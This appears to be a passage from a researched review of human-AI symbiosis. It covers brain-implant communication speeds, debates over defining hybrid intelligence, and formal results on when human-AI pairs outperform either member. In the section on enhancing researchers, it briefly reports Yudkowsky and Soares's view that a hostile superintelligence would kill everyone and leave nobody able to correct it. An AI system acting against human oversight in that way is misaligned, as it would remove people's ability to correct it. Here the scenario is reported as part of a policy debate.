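Musk's argument depends on how slowly people communicate. He expects that an AI able to communicate at trillions of bits per second would get "bored" with people, who manage only a few bits (Fortune, 2024). *Human–AI symbiosis*, an entry on the fan site Muskwiki, quotes his estimate that a person's average output is "less than one bit per second over the course of a day".

The estimate is plausible. Someone who speaks and writes 10,000 words in a day, at perhaps eight bits a word, produces 80,000 bits, or about one bit for each of the day's 86,400 seconds. But the average is low largely because people spend most of the day sleeping, listening or doing other things, so it is a poor measure of how fast they can communicate when they want to. Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics, gives higher figures for people busy with a task. His *The Speed of Human Thought,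 and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* summarises research by Zheng and Meister, which found that perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits per second, although the senses take in gigabits.

Licklider's symbiosis depended on people and computers being different. Musk uses the same word for a plan to make people communicate more like computers, and he says much less than Licklider did about how the two would divide the work.

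### What implants can do

These implants record activity through tiny electrodes in the brain, and software translates it into words or cursor movements. The best evidence of everyday use comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026). The participant, a 45-year-old man, was paralysed and could barely speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

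He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and communicated at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 53% of his 183,060 sentences completely correct straight away and corrected another 13% on screen. Most of the rest were largely correct.

Other devices have been faster or more accurate in shorter tests. Teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported high speeds in 2023, but with many errors. Neuralink announced in October 2026 that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words per minute in the first week. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, notes that Neuralink did not say whether this was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was repeating prepared sentences. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a device that decodes attempted finger movements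 on a keyboard. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives the speeds of smartphone typing and natural conversation for comparison.

| Method | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.6% |
| Card and colleagues' participant, speaking aloud | 30.6 | Under 1% |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | |
| Card and colleagues' participant, speaking silently | 49.7 | 3.5% |
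| Stanford implant, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |
| UCSF implant, 2023 | 78 | About 25% |
| Natural conversation | 160 | |

The two rows for Card and colleagues' participant come from tests in which he repeated sentences from a screen. He could go faster, and found it less tiring, when he moved his face without making a sound. The implant still depends on attempted movements, so it replaces his voice without giving him a faster way to turn thoughts into words.

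Trials have also moved towards free conversation. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first user of its fully implanted device had chosen her own words in a phone call with her grandchildren. These are large gains for people who had lost their speech, but no implant has yet matched the speed of ordinary conversation.

Cursor control has come closer to enhancing normal ability. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* gives 3.7 bits per second as the best result from a 2017 Stanford study, and reports Musk's prediction that implants will beat that record by orders of magnitude. In January 2026, Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* reported that one Neuralink participant had passed 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. The participant's rate was roughly three times the Stanford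 result. At 10 bits per second, a person would still be a hundred billion times slower than a machine sending one terabit per second.

### Whether a faster connection would make people cleverer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people would use such implants widely any time soon. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline, and one study found that Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency and memory. Severely disabled patients may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person would want a substantial benefit and could get most of what a computer offers by using a screen and keyboard. Musk himself told Axios that phones and computers already form a "tertiary layer" on people's cognition.

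Bostrom also argued that extra data would not help people think faster. The retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. To use much more data, people would need upgrades to all the brain areas that interpret information, which is almost the whole brain. But anyone who could build those upgrades would already have human-level AI, and could run it outside a person's head.

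This is a strong objection to faster input, but Musk's complaint is about output. Card and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of how much faster output would help. Their participant communicated 1,960,163 words, which at 56 words per minute would take about 580 hours, or 15% of the time the system was on. The figures suggest that a decoder ten times as fast would have saved most of those hours but left the other 85% largely unchanged, since he spent some of that time moving a cursor and some not using the system at all. However, one man with a tiring illness is an imperfect guide to healthy people.

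A faster connection does not necessarily carry more meaning. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) distinguishes the number of signals an interface can handle from the neural information in them and from what a person actually expresses or does. With twice as many electrodes, a person may express or do much less than twice as much. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya makes a similar point by comparing people with bonobos, whose eyes and ears work at much the same rates as ours. But bonobos lack human language, which lets people say far more through the same channels and which Engelbart would have counted as a means of augmentation.

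### Smarter researchers before superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. They still want to enhance people, but they reject Musk's goal of keeping up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, published on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call that attempt "doomed". They argue that if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

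Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to solve the problem of alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Governments would first have to stop the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment must then succeed on the first try, because a hostile superintelligence would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might see their own blind spots and develop an adequate theory, or failing that, design better treaties and institutions.

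In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares address the concern that enhancement raises its own alignment problem, since it also creates minds more capable than ours. They reply that modestly smarter people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They consider enhancement the most promising of several strategies to pursue after a shutdown, but don't claim it would be easy.

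The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2025), makes a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, using a "reversal test" that Bostrom helped devise. The argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

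The first step is disputable, because less intelligent people might never have invented nuclear weapons or come close to superintelligence. Even if the conclusion holds when AI development has stopped, it may not hold when enhanced people can join AI companies.

### Timing and the size of the gain

Some biological methods would take decades. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could, for instance, have a clinic test several embryos and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. If the predictions are well calibrated, the average gain is

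gain = *i* × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the predictions among the embryos, and *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo is expected to stand above the average. With ten embryos, *i* is about 1.54. If *s* were three IQ points, the child would gain 4.6 points on average, which is far from a step beyond Einstein. A child conceived in 2027 would reach 25 in the early 2050s.

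At AI's present pace, that is much too late without a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so they put the shutdown first. But if the halt collapsed after ten years, the enhanced children would still be in primary school. Governments able to enforce a halt for 30 years would already have achieved much of the cooperation that smarter people were supposed to make possible. A safe method for enhancing adults would shorten the wait considerably. Yudkowsky and Soares worry, though, that brain research might produce a partial understanding of how the brain stores information, which might help AI developers before it helps anyone else.

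### Judgement and access

More intelligent people probably would not be better at noticing their own blind spots. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that participants with higher cognitive ability had at least as strong a tendency as others to see biases more readily in other people than in themselves. The study covered only the ordinary range of ability, so it can't rule out a change far above that range, but it gives no reason to expect one.

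Yudkowsky and Soares find it reassuring that enhanced people would keep human emotions, whereas Vinge worried about those same emotions in a much more powerful mind. Both could be right if the danger grows with the size of the enhancement. The safety proposal would then need a gain in intelligence large enough for people to solve a problem that today's researchers have not solved, but small enough to leave their motives familiar.

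Musk told Axios that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not hold a monopoly. Doing that with implants would require surgery on a large share of humanity, and most people would depend on the few companies that make and update the devices. 江流川 notes that even for patients, the costs of surgery, maintenance and training are unresolved. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan might need only a small number of enhanced researchers, which would make access much cheaper to provide but bring back Vinge's elite. Everyone else would have to rely on that group to say when superintelligence was safe to build, and could do little to check the answer.

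## Hybrid intelligence and the dispute over its definition, 1990 to 2026

Musk hopes that implants will make people communicate more like computers. Hybrid intelligence researchers kept the older assumption that people and machines are useful to each other because they differ. But they have never agreed on what the term covers, partly because several groups arrived at it separately.

In 1990, the Soviet psychologist and engineer Valerii Venda published a book on systems of hybrid intelligence, by which he meant groups of people who solve problems with information technology adapted to each member and to the whole group. In China, the State Council's 2017 plan for AI made "hybrid-augmented intelligence" a national research priority. Nanning Zheng and colleagues described two versions of it that year. In one, a person steps in when the program has low confidence in its answer. In the other,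 engineers build a model of human cognition into the program, which might count as hybrid-augmented intelligence even with no person present.

### People as helpers of AI systems

Kamar (2016), working at Microsoft Research, proposed in *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* that AI systems should call on people for whatever the systems did badly. To do this, a system needs to estimate its own accuracy and model its human helpers' skills, availability and cost.

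Kamar's main example was CrowdSynth, a program for Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify images of objects in the sky. Computer vision software first measured 453 features of each image. CrowdSynth used these features and past votes to estimate how accurate the automatic analysis and each volunteer were. It then compared the expected value of one more vote with the cost of getting it, and stopped asking when another vote was no longer worthwhile. Horvitz, who also worked on CrowdSynth, had used similar reasoning in LookOut to calculate when to offer help rather than when to request it.

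The calculation is hard because a single vote is weak evidence. If no single vote could change the program's current answer, the next vote has no value by itself, although five more might reverse the answer. CrowdSynth therefore had to consider long sequences of possible votes. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the planner sampled some of them instead of checking them all.

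CrowdSynth matched the best accuracy of the original Galaxy Zoo system with 47% of the workers. On a fixed budget, it gained 2.4 times as much as a program that assigned workers at random. These results show that CrowdSynth saved human effort, but not that people and machines together classified galaxies better than the full crowd did.

Kamar also described a way for people to train a program that is learning how to act. In earlier methods, a teacher watched the program all the time and decided when to give advice. In the newer method, the program requests advice and the teacher then checks its decision. The program learned about as much with less of the teacher's attention, which matters because Bainbridge had shown that people are bad at keeping watch.

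Licklider had complained that SAGE left people aiding the machine, and people had much the same role in hybrid intelligence as Kamar's group practised it. Kamar thought this role would eventually be too limited. The driver of a partly self-driving car, for example, shares in the driving rather than just answering the car's requests, so the car's software would have to work out how to support the driver as well as how to steer.

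### The definition of 2019

Dellermann and colleagues cited Kamar but set a much higher standard. They defined hybrid intelligence as "the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial ...", with three conditions:

- The person and the AI work collectively, so what each does depends on what the other does. Their goals may still conflict, for instance when someone plays against an AI system to teach it an opponent's tactics.
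- The results are superior, meaning that the pair performs a task at a level neither could have reached without the other.
- Both sides keep learning from each other, so the system improves as a whole and so does each member. Anyone evaluating it must therefore measure what the person and the AI have each learned, as well as their joint result.

Dellermann and colleagues' definition requires people and AI to help each other at the same time. Help in only one direction does not qualify, whether a forecast helps a manager decide (AI in the loop of human intelligence) or people label data to train a model (human intelligence in the loop of AI).

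Their case for combining people and machines rests on another list of abilities. It assigns intuition, creativity, empathy and flexibility to people, and repetitive work, consistent weighing of many factors and recognition of complex patterns to machines. Fitts and colleagues had assigned pattern recognition to people in 1951. The new list also gives people the "broken-leg" cases, which past data doesn't cover. A formula may correctly predict for years that a man will go to the cinema on Fridays, but a friend who knows he broke his leg one Friday morning will make a better prediction for that day.

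Dellermann and colleagues expected this division of labour to last for decades, because they thought AI that could handle many kinds of task was still a long way off. Licklider had justified symbiosis in much the same way, as an arrangement for the years before machines could manage alone.

### Whether AlphaGo qualifies

Dellermann and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It first learned from the moves of expert human players and eventually surpassed them. It then played moves that nobody had thought of, and professional players began to experiment. Their paper quotes the champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that AlphaGo's play "makes us feel more free".

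It is doubtful whether AlphaGo worked collectively with anyone. The definition allows opposed goals, and each player's move in a match depends on the other's, so a match could count as collective work, but then so would every game of Go between a person and a program. The hybrid intelligence centre at Aarhus University in Denmark adopted the three conditions because people had used the term so loosely. Its stricter version requires the person and the AI to work towards a goal of the whole system, even if their own sub-goals differ. Lee and AlphaGo had no such goal. One could say that AlphaGo and the world's Go players were jointly finding out how to play Go well, but then the "system" is an entire profession over several years.

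The example more clearly fails the condition of superior results. AlphaGo beat people by playing alone, so there is no joint score to compare with its own. Counting AlphaGo itself as the combination, because it learned from human games, would also make any language model working by itself hybrid, since it learned from human writing. The human games also turned out to be unnecessary. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without them, and it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

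The example is strongest on mutual learning, although the learning happened in two separate stages. AlphaGo first learned from records of people's old games, and players later learned from AlphaGo without teaching it anything in return. Zhou also described a change in style, which is not necessarily a gain in skill.

So AlphaGo meets only one of the three conditions, and that one loosely. Dellermann and colleagues did call it an indicator of the "potential" of hybrid intelligence, a weaker claim than calling it an instance. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey, also used AlphaGo to illustrate how people and AI learn from each other. The example also fits poorly with the list of abilities, which assigned creativity to people, because the creativity of the machine's moves impressed the professionals.

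### The Dutch research agenda

The largest organised effort on hybrid intelligence is in the Netherlands. According to Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, the Dutch government granted €20 million over ten years to researchers at six universities. Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) puts the sum at €19 million. Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam leads the programme, which runs until 2029. His team also started a conference series, Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence, which met first in Amsterdam, then in Munich and Malmö, with Pisa to follow.

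Members of the programme set out its plan in 2020. Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, defined the term as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them and achieves goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". Their subtitle begins with Engelbart's phrase "Augmenting Human Intellect", though their list of references includes neither him nor Licklider. They divided the work into four challenges:

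| Challenge | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | How can AI systems work in synergy with people? | People do not always accept orders from software, and they react to surprises differently from programs |
| Adaptive | How can the systems learn from people and their surroundings? | A system that keeps changing is harder to keep safe |
| Responsible | How can developers ensure that the systems behave ethically and legally? | Values such as privacy are too abstract to serve as design requirements |
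| Explainable | How can people and AI share and explain their awareness, goals and strategies? | People want one or two causes, not the full chain of events |

Collaboration requires a theory of mind, a model of what somebody else believes and wants. People also use second-order models, such as "she thinks that I plan to go right". Akata and colleagues cite simulations by de Weerd and colleagues in which software agents with a second-order theory of mind did better in both competitive and cooperative situations. Akata and colleagues wanted machines to use such models to plan with people and to notice when a colleague was showing a familiar bias, such as looking only for evidence that supports their view.

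The challenges also interfere with each other. Engineers can explain why an adaptive system gave certain advice in March only if they have a record of what it had learned by then. An explanation also has to suit the person who asks for it. Someone who was refused a loan wants to know why the bank rejected their application but accepted a similar one, so a list of everything that influenced the score is little help.

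*Hybrid Intelligence for Digital Humanities* (2024) shortens the four to the "CARE principles" and treats them as capabilities that an AI system should have. This wording shows that the agenda's requirements fall mostly on the machine rather than the person. Dellermann and colleagues required both the person and the machine to learn, whereas Akata and colleagues required adaptation mainly from the AI. Engelbart's concern with training the user is almost absent from their agenda.

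Akata and colleagues described three scenarios. In one, a teacher, a therapist and a small robot help a child with learning difficulties. In another, a robot dog keeps a teenager with leukaemia company in hospital, answers simple questions about diet or the day's schedule, and passes medical questions to the right member of staff. In the third, a scientist asks a virtual assistant about a chemical compound. The assistant searches databases, reads recent papers and emails their authors, and the two conclude that somebody has already tested the compound and found it does not work.

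The scientist could have done the search alone, in weeks instead of a day, so this is a case of augmentation, though a large one. By December 2026, AI agents can do most of that search by themselves, which leaves the scientist less to add than Akata and colleagues imagined. They called their scenarios preliminary. The one trial they describe in any detail, with 75 children aged 8 to 11, compared ways for a robot to get to know a child, some of which worked much better than others. It tested only one component of a hybrid system, so it could not show whether a hybrid team does better than its members working alone.

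### Tool or partner

Some researchers have used the term far more broadly. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) treats hybrid intelligence as a category that includes mixed-initiative software and interactive machine learning. This definition would cover Horvitz's LookOut, which offered to put meetings in a calendar. The paper sorts hybrid systems by how closely the person and machine are coupled and by how much authority each has.

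In a January 2026 review of the field, Tong found that some writers used "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence interchangeably, while others warned against confusing hybrid with symbiotic intelligence. He proposed defining the terms by their history. Augmentation would refer to Engelbart's idea of a tool that a person controls, and symbiosis to Licklider's idea of a partnership in which each side adapts to the other. He thinks the choice matters in practice because a team that believes it is building a tool will put human control first, while one that believes it is building a partner may give the AI more autonomy.

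Tong's practical point is good, but his history is too simple. Licklider did not see the computer as an equal, and Engelbart's "clerk" did some of the work of a partner. Tong himself calls Engelbart's H-LAM/T system an integrated system that a person inhabits.

Mutual adaptation describes Engelbart's work at least as well as Licklider's. Engelbart's staff at SRI kept adjusting their tools and methods to suit each other. The computer did not learn anything by itself, so this was not the kind of adaptation Tong has in mind, but both sides of the system changed. Licklider said much less about how users would have to change.

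Tong's split works better for present-day writers. Shneiderman, who had argued with Maes in 1997, now says he prefers "supertools" to intelligent teammates. He denies that more automation must mean less human control and recommends designs with plenty of both. Tong illustrates this with the digital camera, which automates a great deal but lets the photographer decide how the picture looks. Yet Tong's own conclusion doesn't fit his split. He expects lasting gains when AI becomes an "internalized cognitive component" of the person, and he calls the result symbiotic even though it makes AI a part of the person rather than a colleague.

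Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, reunites augmentation and symbiosis as one tradition, concerned with how computers enhance what people can do. He proposes studying the interaction itself instead. Two illustrators might each produce an equally good poster with AI, one by trading sketches with the program for an hour and the other by accepting its first attempt. The posters would score the same, but a record of who changed what, and when, would distinguish the two cases. It could show whether the person contributed, but not whether the contribution improved the poster.

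*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) questions whether hybrid intelligence is a new subject, treating it as collective intelligence in a group whose members are of different kinds. Dellermann and colleagues had separated hybrid from collective intelligence because the latter usually concerns similar individuals, such as a crowd of people or a school of fish. The 2026 paper argues that research on human groups and on teams of AI programs already supplies most of the tools. One of its themes is redundancy, meaning that several members know or do the same thing. According to the paper, redundancy is a minor concern among people but becomes central once they work with AI.

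### A radiologist and an AI-marked scan

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) make two distinctions that earlier writers often blurred. One concerns what happens if the person does nothing. A radiologist is in the loop if her clinic cannot issue a report until she signs it, and her signature works as a gate. She is on the loop if the AI issues reports by default and she can stop one, and her veto works as a switch. A signature counts as a gate even if she signs every report without reading it.

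Their other distinction is about how she reaches her judgement. They call the arrangement complementary if she could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means, and hybrid if her judgement could not have had the same content without the system. The clearest hybrid case is a surgeon who decides where to cut using a headset that displays the boundaries of structures hidden beneath the tissue.

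Baum and Laux class a radiologist who reviews an AI-marked mammogram as complementary, because she examines the image herself and considers the patient's history. That seems right if the AI draws a box around a small shadow and she then notices its irregular edge on a second look. She might well have missed it on a busy afternoon, but she could have seen it, and the test depends only on what was possible in principle.

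The case is harder to classify if the AI gives a high risk score to a scan that looks normal to her, and she orders a biopsy because of the score. She could not have reached that judgement from the image, so the arrangement is hybrid by the test as stated. But Baum and Laux also say that a hybrid system shapes how a person perceives or reasons and does not merely add to her data, and a risk score is data. They count a judge who weighs a computer's risk score as complementary, so they would probably say the same of her, although the two parts of their test then conflict.

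Long use could also turn a complementary arrangement into a hybrid one. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its predictions have changed which patients look in danger. A radiologist who had come to look for whatever the AI usually marks would be in the same position, even when reading an unmarked scan. Baum and Laux accept that this is a matter of degree.

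For Baum and Laux, then, hybridity is not an achievement, and it is a hazard when the person is supposed to check the AI. If the radiologist has learned to read scans as the AI does, she is more likely to miss the same cancers, so her check adds less. A pair that is complementary in their sense may therefore be more likely to achieve synergy than one they would call hybrid.

### Definitions that require success

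The main definitions differ on whether a system has to work well in order to count:

| Source | What makes a system hybrid | Must it beat both members alone? | Who must learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamar | People supply abilities that an AI system lacks | No | Nobody, though the AI may |
| Dellermann and colleagues | Joint work, superior results and mutual learning | Yes | Both |
| Akata and colleagues | People and AI reach goals that neither could reach alone | Yes | The AI |
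| Baum and Laux | The person could not form the same judgement without the system | No | Nobody |

If hybrid intelligence must by definition outperform both of its members, it can never fail, just as a treatment that fails is never called a cure. Studying how often it fails is then meaningless. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people and an AI judging hotel reviews together did worse than the AI alone, so this definition would exclude them rather than count them as a poor example of hybrid intelligence. A designer also cannot know whether a system is hybrid until somebody has tested it, and the answer may change when the next model comes out.

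The wording of the definition partly avoids this problem. Dellermann and colleagues defined hybrid intelligence as an ability, and *The future of human-AI collaboration* (2021), which uses nearly the same definition, describes systems that "have the ability" to achieve superior results. A hybrid system could therefore do worse than the AI alone on some days and remain hybrid, just as a good pianist who plays badly one evening can still play the piano. But it must outperform the AI under some conditions, and a pair that never has would still fall outside the definition.

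Even then, the conditions can conflict. Suppose a person scores 70% on some task, the AI 75% and the pair 82%, so synergy is 7 points. After a year of learning from each other, the person scores 75%, the AI 90% and the pair 89%. Both members and the pair have improved, as the learning condition requires, but synergy is now −1 point and the system no longer qualifies. This is a realistic danger whenever the AI learns faster than the person, and the AI may learn from the person the skills that made the person useful to the pair.

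It seems better to define the system by how it works and to measure whether it learns and achieves superior results. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) quotes a definition of this kind, which describes human-AI teaming as a process in which people and partly autonomous AI systems with complementary capabilities depend on each other and work towards a common goal. A team can meet that definition without achieving superior results. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* also acknowledges that a hybrid group may amplify human intelligence or "quietly" erode it. However, the term then covers many ordinary systems, including some that Dellermann and colleagues wanted to exclude, and becomes less useful as a goal.

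## Complementarity as a measurable quantity, 2021 to 2025

Because hybrid systems can fail, researchers need to measure whether they succeed and work out what their success depends on. Until about 2020, many relied on an easier test, citing experiments in which people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight such studies and found that in each, the AI alone would have done better than people working with it. In one, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly by themselves and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone scored 87%.

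Bansal and colleagues looked for synergy, where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, and designed experiments that gave it a fair chance of appearing. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. On the reviews, they paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

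People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were more accurate on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI tended to make people accept its answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out.

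The AI raised people's accuracy by about 2% on the book reviews and by 20% on the logic questions. Bansal and colleagues explain the difference partly by the fact that there were fewer book reviews than logic questions that people got wrong and the AI got right.

### The limit on choosing between two answers

Suppose a pair must give either the person's answer or the AI's. It can be right only when at least one of them is right, so

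lowest possible error of the pair = share of cases that both get wrong

Take a yes-no task in which the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the AI gets wrong. In 100 cases, one would expect:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 2 |

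If the pair always chose correctly when its members disagreed, it would get 98 cases right. But if the person overrode the AI in a random half of the 26 disagreements, the pair would get 72 + 13 = 85 right on average, five fewer than the AI alone.

The person therefore has to override the AI selectively. Let *s* be the share of the AI's eight correctable mistakes that the person does correct, and *f* the share of the 18 correct answers that the person wrongly overrides. Then

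cases right out of 100 = 90 + 8*s* − 18*f*

Synergy requires 8*s* to exceed 18*f*, so the person must be more than 2.25 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. Someone who corrected three-quarters of the mistakes and overrode a quarter of the correct answers would bring the pair to 91.5.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this rule for yes-no tasks. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the pair never abandons an answer on which both agree, the pair achieves synergy exactly when the person is right more than half the times they override the AI. They applied their analysis to seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. In one of the others, 12 radiologists judged knee scans with a simulated AI. They kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and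 were right 202 times, or 46%. The radiologists scored 76% alone and 77% with the AI, which scored 80% on its own.

To meet the condition, the person needs some clue in the individual case, such as an unusual feature in a scan. Someone who knows only that the AI is right 90% of the time and that they are right 80% should always follow the AI, and the pair then does exactly as well as the AI. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on overall accuracy cannot in general produce synergy.

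Overlapping errors lower the limit. If the person were wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, even perfect choices would give only 90.

### Correlated errors

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a person's and a machine's judgments can overlap before combining them stops helping. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and ovens, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same photographs. The people never saw the networks' answers, which a statistical model later combined with theirs, taking into account how confident each person and network was.

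Their test was stricter than the test for synergy, because a person working with a machine had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. The comparison is useful because a second opinion often helps, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

In the model, each party gives every category a score, which varies randomly from picture to picture. Let *h* be how far the person's average score for the right category stands above that for a wrong one, measured in standard deviations of this random variation, and let *m* be the same for the machine. A larger value means a more accurate party. The correlation ρ is 0 if the random variations of two parties are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If people and machines vary by the same amount, the strength *r* of the combined evidence is given by:

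- two people: *r*² = 2*h*² / (1 + ρₕₕ)
- two machines: *r*² = 2*m*² / (1 + ρₘₘ)
- a person and a machine: *r*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2ρₕₘ*hm*) / (1 − ρₕₘ²)

The mixed pair is the most accurate if its *r* is the largest. When the person and the machine are equally accurate, this means they must correlate less with each other than two people or two machines do. Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, and about 0.7 between two people or two machines. With these figures, adding a second person strengthens one person's evidence by about 8%, while adding an equally accurate machine strengthens it by about 20%.

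A less accurate partner can still help, within limits. With the same correlations, the mixed pair beats two machines only while *m* is no more than about 27% larger than *h*. In 320 comparisons with different networks and levels of distortion, Steyvers and colleagues likewise found that the mixed pair won only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow band. They calculated that a limit would remain even if the person's and the machine's errors were completely uncorrelated.

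These results may overstate the accuracy of a human-AI pair, because a program trained on pictures with known answers combined the two judgments, and a person who sees the AI's answer may weigh it less well. Much of the program's advantage came from confidence ratings. On the most distorted images, using both parties' confidence and their typical mistakes raised the human-AI pair's accuracy from 64% to 75%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapted the method to people and language models, using a measure of the language model's uncertainty as its confidence.

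Newer models may make errors too similar to people's to complement them well. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derived its own conditions on correlated errors and found that current models did not naturally meet them on several sets of real-world forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

### Relying on the right party in the right cases

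Low correlation creates an opportunity, but somebody still has to use it. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, showed how with an imaginary doctor and algorithm grading the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average the doctor is wrong by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient record, and the doctor gives different weight to his or her own judgement on each:

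| Type of record | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The joint error for each type is the weighted average of the two separate errors. For type A, it is 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × 0.20, or about 0.44. The pair's error on each type is no lower than that of the member better at that type, but its average error across both types is lower than either member's.

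Donahue and colleagues proved that if the algorithm is better on average, there is synergy exactly when

(*H* − *A*) × average weight on the person < Cov(weight on the person, *a* − *h*)

Here *H* and *A* are the average errors of the person and the algorithm, and *h* and *a* are their errors on a particular type of case. The covariance on the right is large when the person's judgement gets more weight on the types where the algorithm does relatively badly. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the pair's advantage over the algorithm.

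That advantage can disappear when the two parties' strengths are less pronounced. If the doctor's errors were 1.0 and 0.5 and the algorithm's were 0.35 and 0.65, their averages would not change, but the covariance would fall to 0.1. With the same weights, the joint error would be 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If the doctor also relied on the wrong party, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the joint error would be 0.79, worse than either party alone.

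In this model, synergy is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if the person always gets the same weight. The two parties don't need opposite strengths. Both may do worse on type A, as long as the difference in their performance varies enough between types.

Donahue and colleagues also proved that a pair cannot both achieve synergy and improve on the unaided person for every type of case. In the table, the doctor's error on type B rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If type B were mostly patients of one ethnic group, those patients would be worse off even though the average error had fallen. Donahue and colleagues describe their result as at least one group doing worse, but they prove only that at least one group gains nothing. For example, a doctor who used the algorithm on type A but ignored it on type B would keep the type B error at 0.35.

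The rule about constant weights depends on how the model combines the person's and the AI's contributions. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, averaged the two answers rather than the two errors. If a person undervalues a house by $50,000 and an AI overvalues it by the same amount, the average of their estimates is exactly right. Donahue and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the joint error always lies between the two separate errors. Their result therefore suits choices between two diagnoses better than numerical estimates.

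Rastogi and colleagues proposed two measures of how the best possible combination would share the work:

- across-instance complementarity = variance of the weight on the person from case to case
- within-instance complementarity = 1 − average of (weight on the person − weight on the AI)²

If the AI decides two cases out of four and the person decides the other two, the across-instance measure is 0.25, its maximum, and the within-instance measure is 0. If the person has a weight of 0.3 in every case, the across-instance measure is 0 and the within-instance measure is 0.84. Neither measure shows how much the combination gains.

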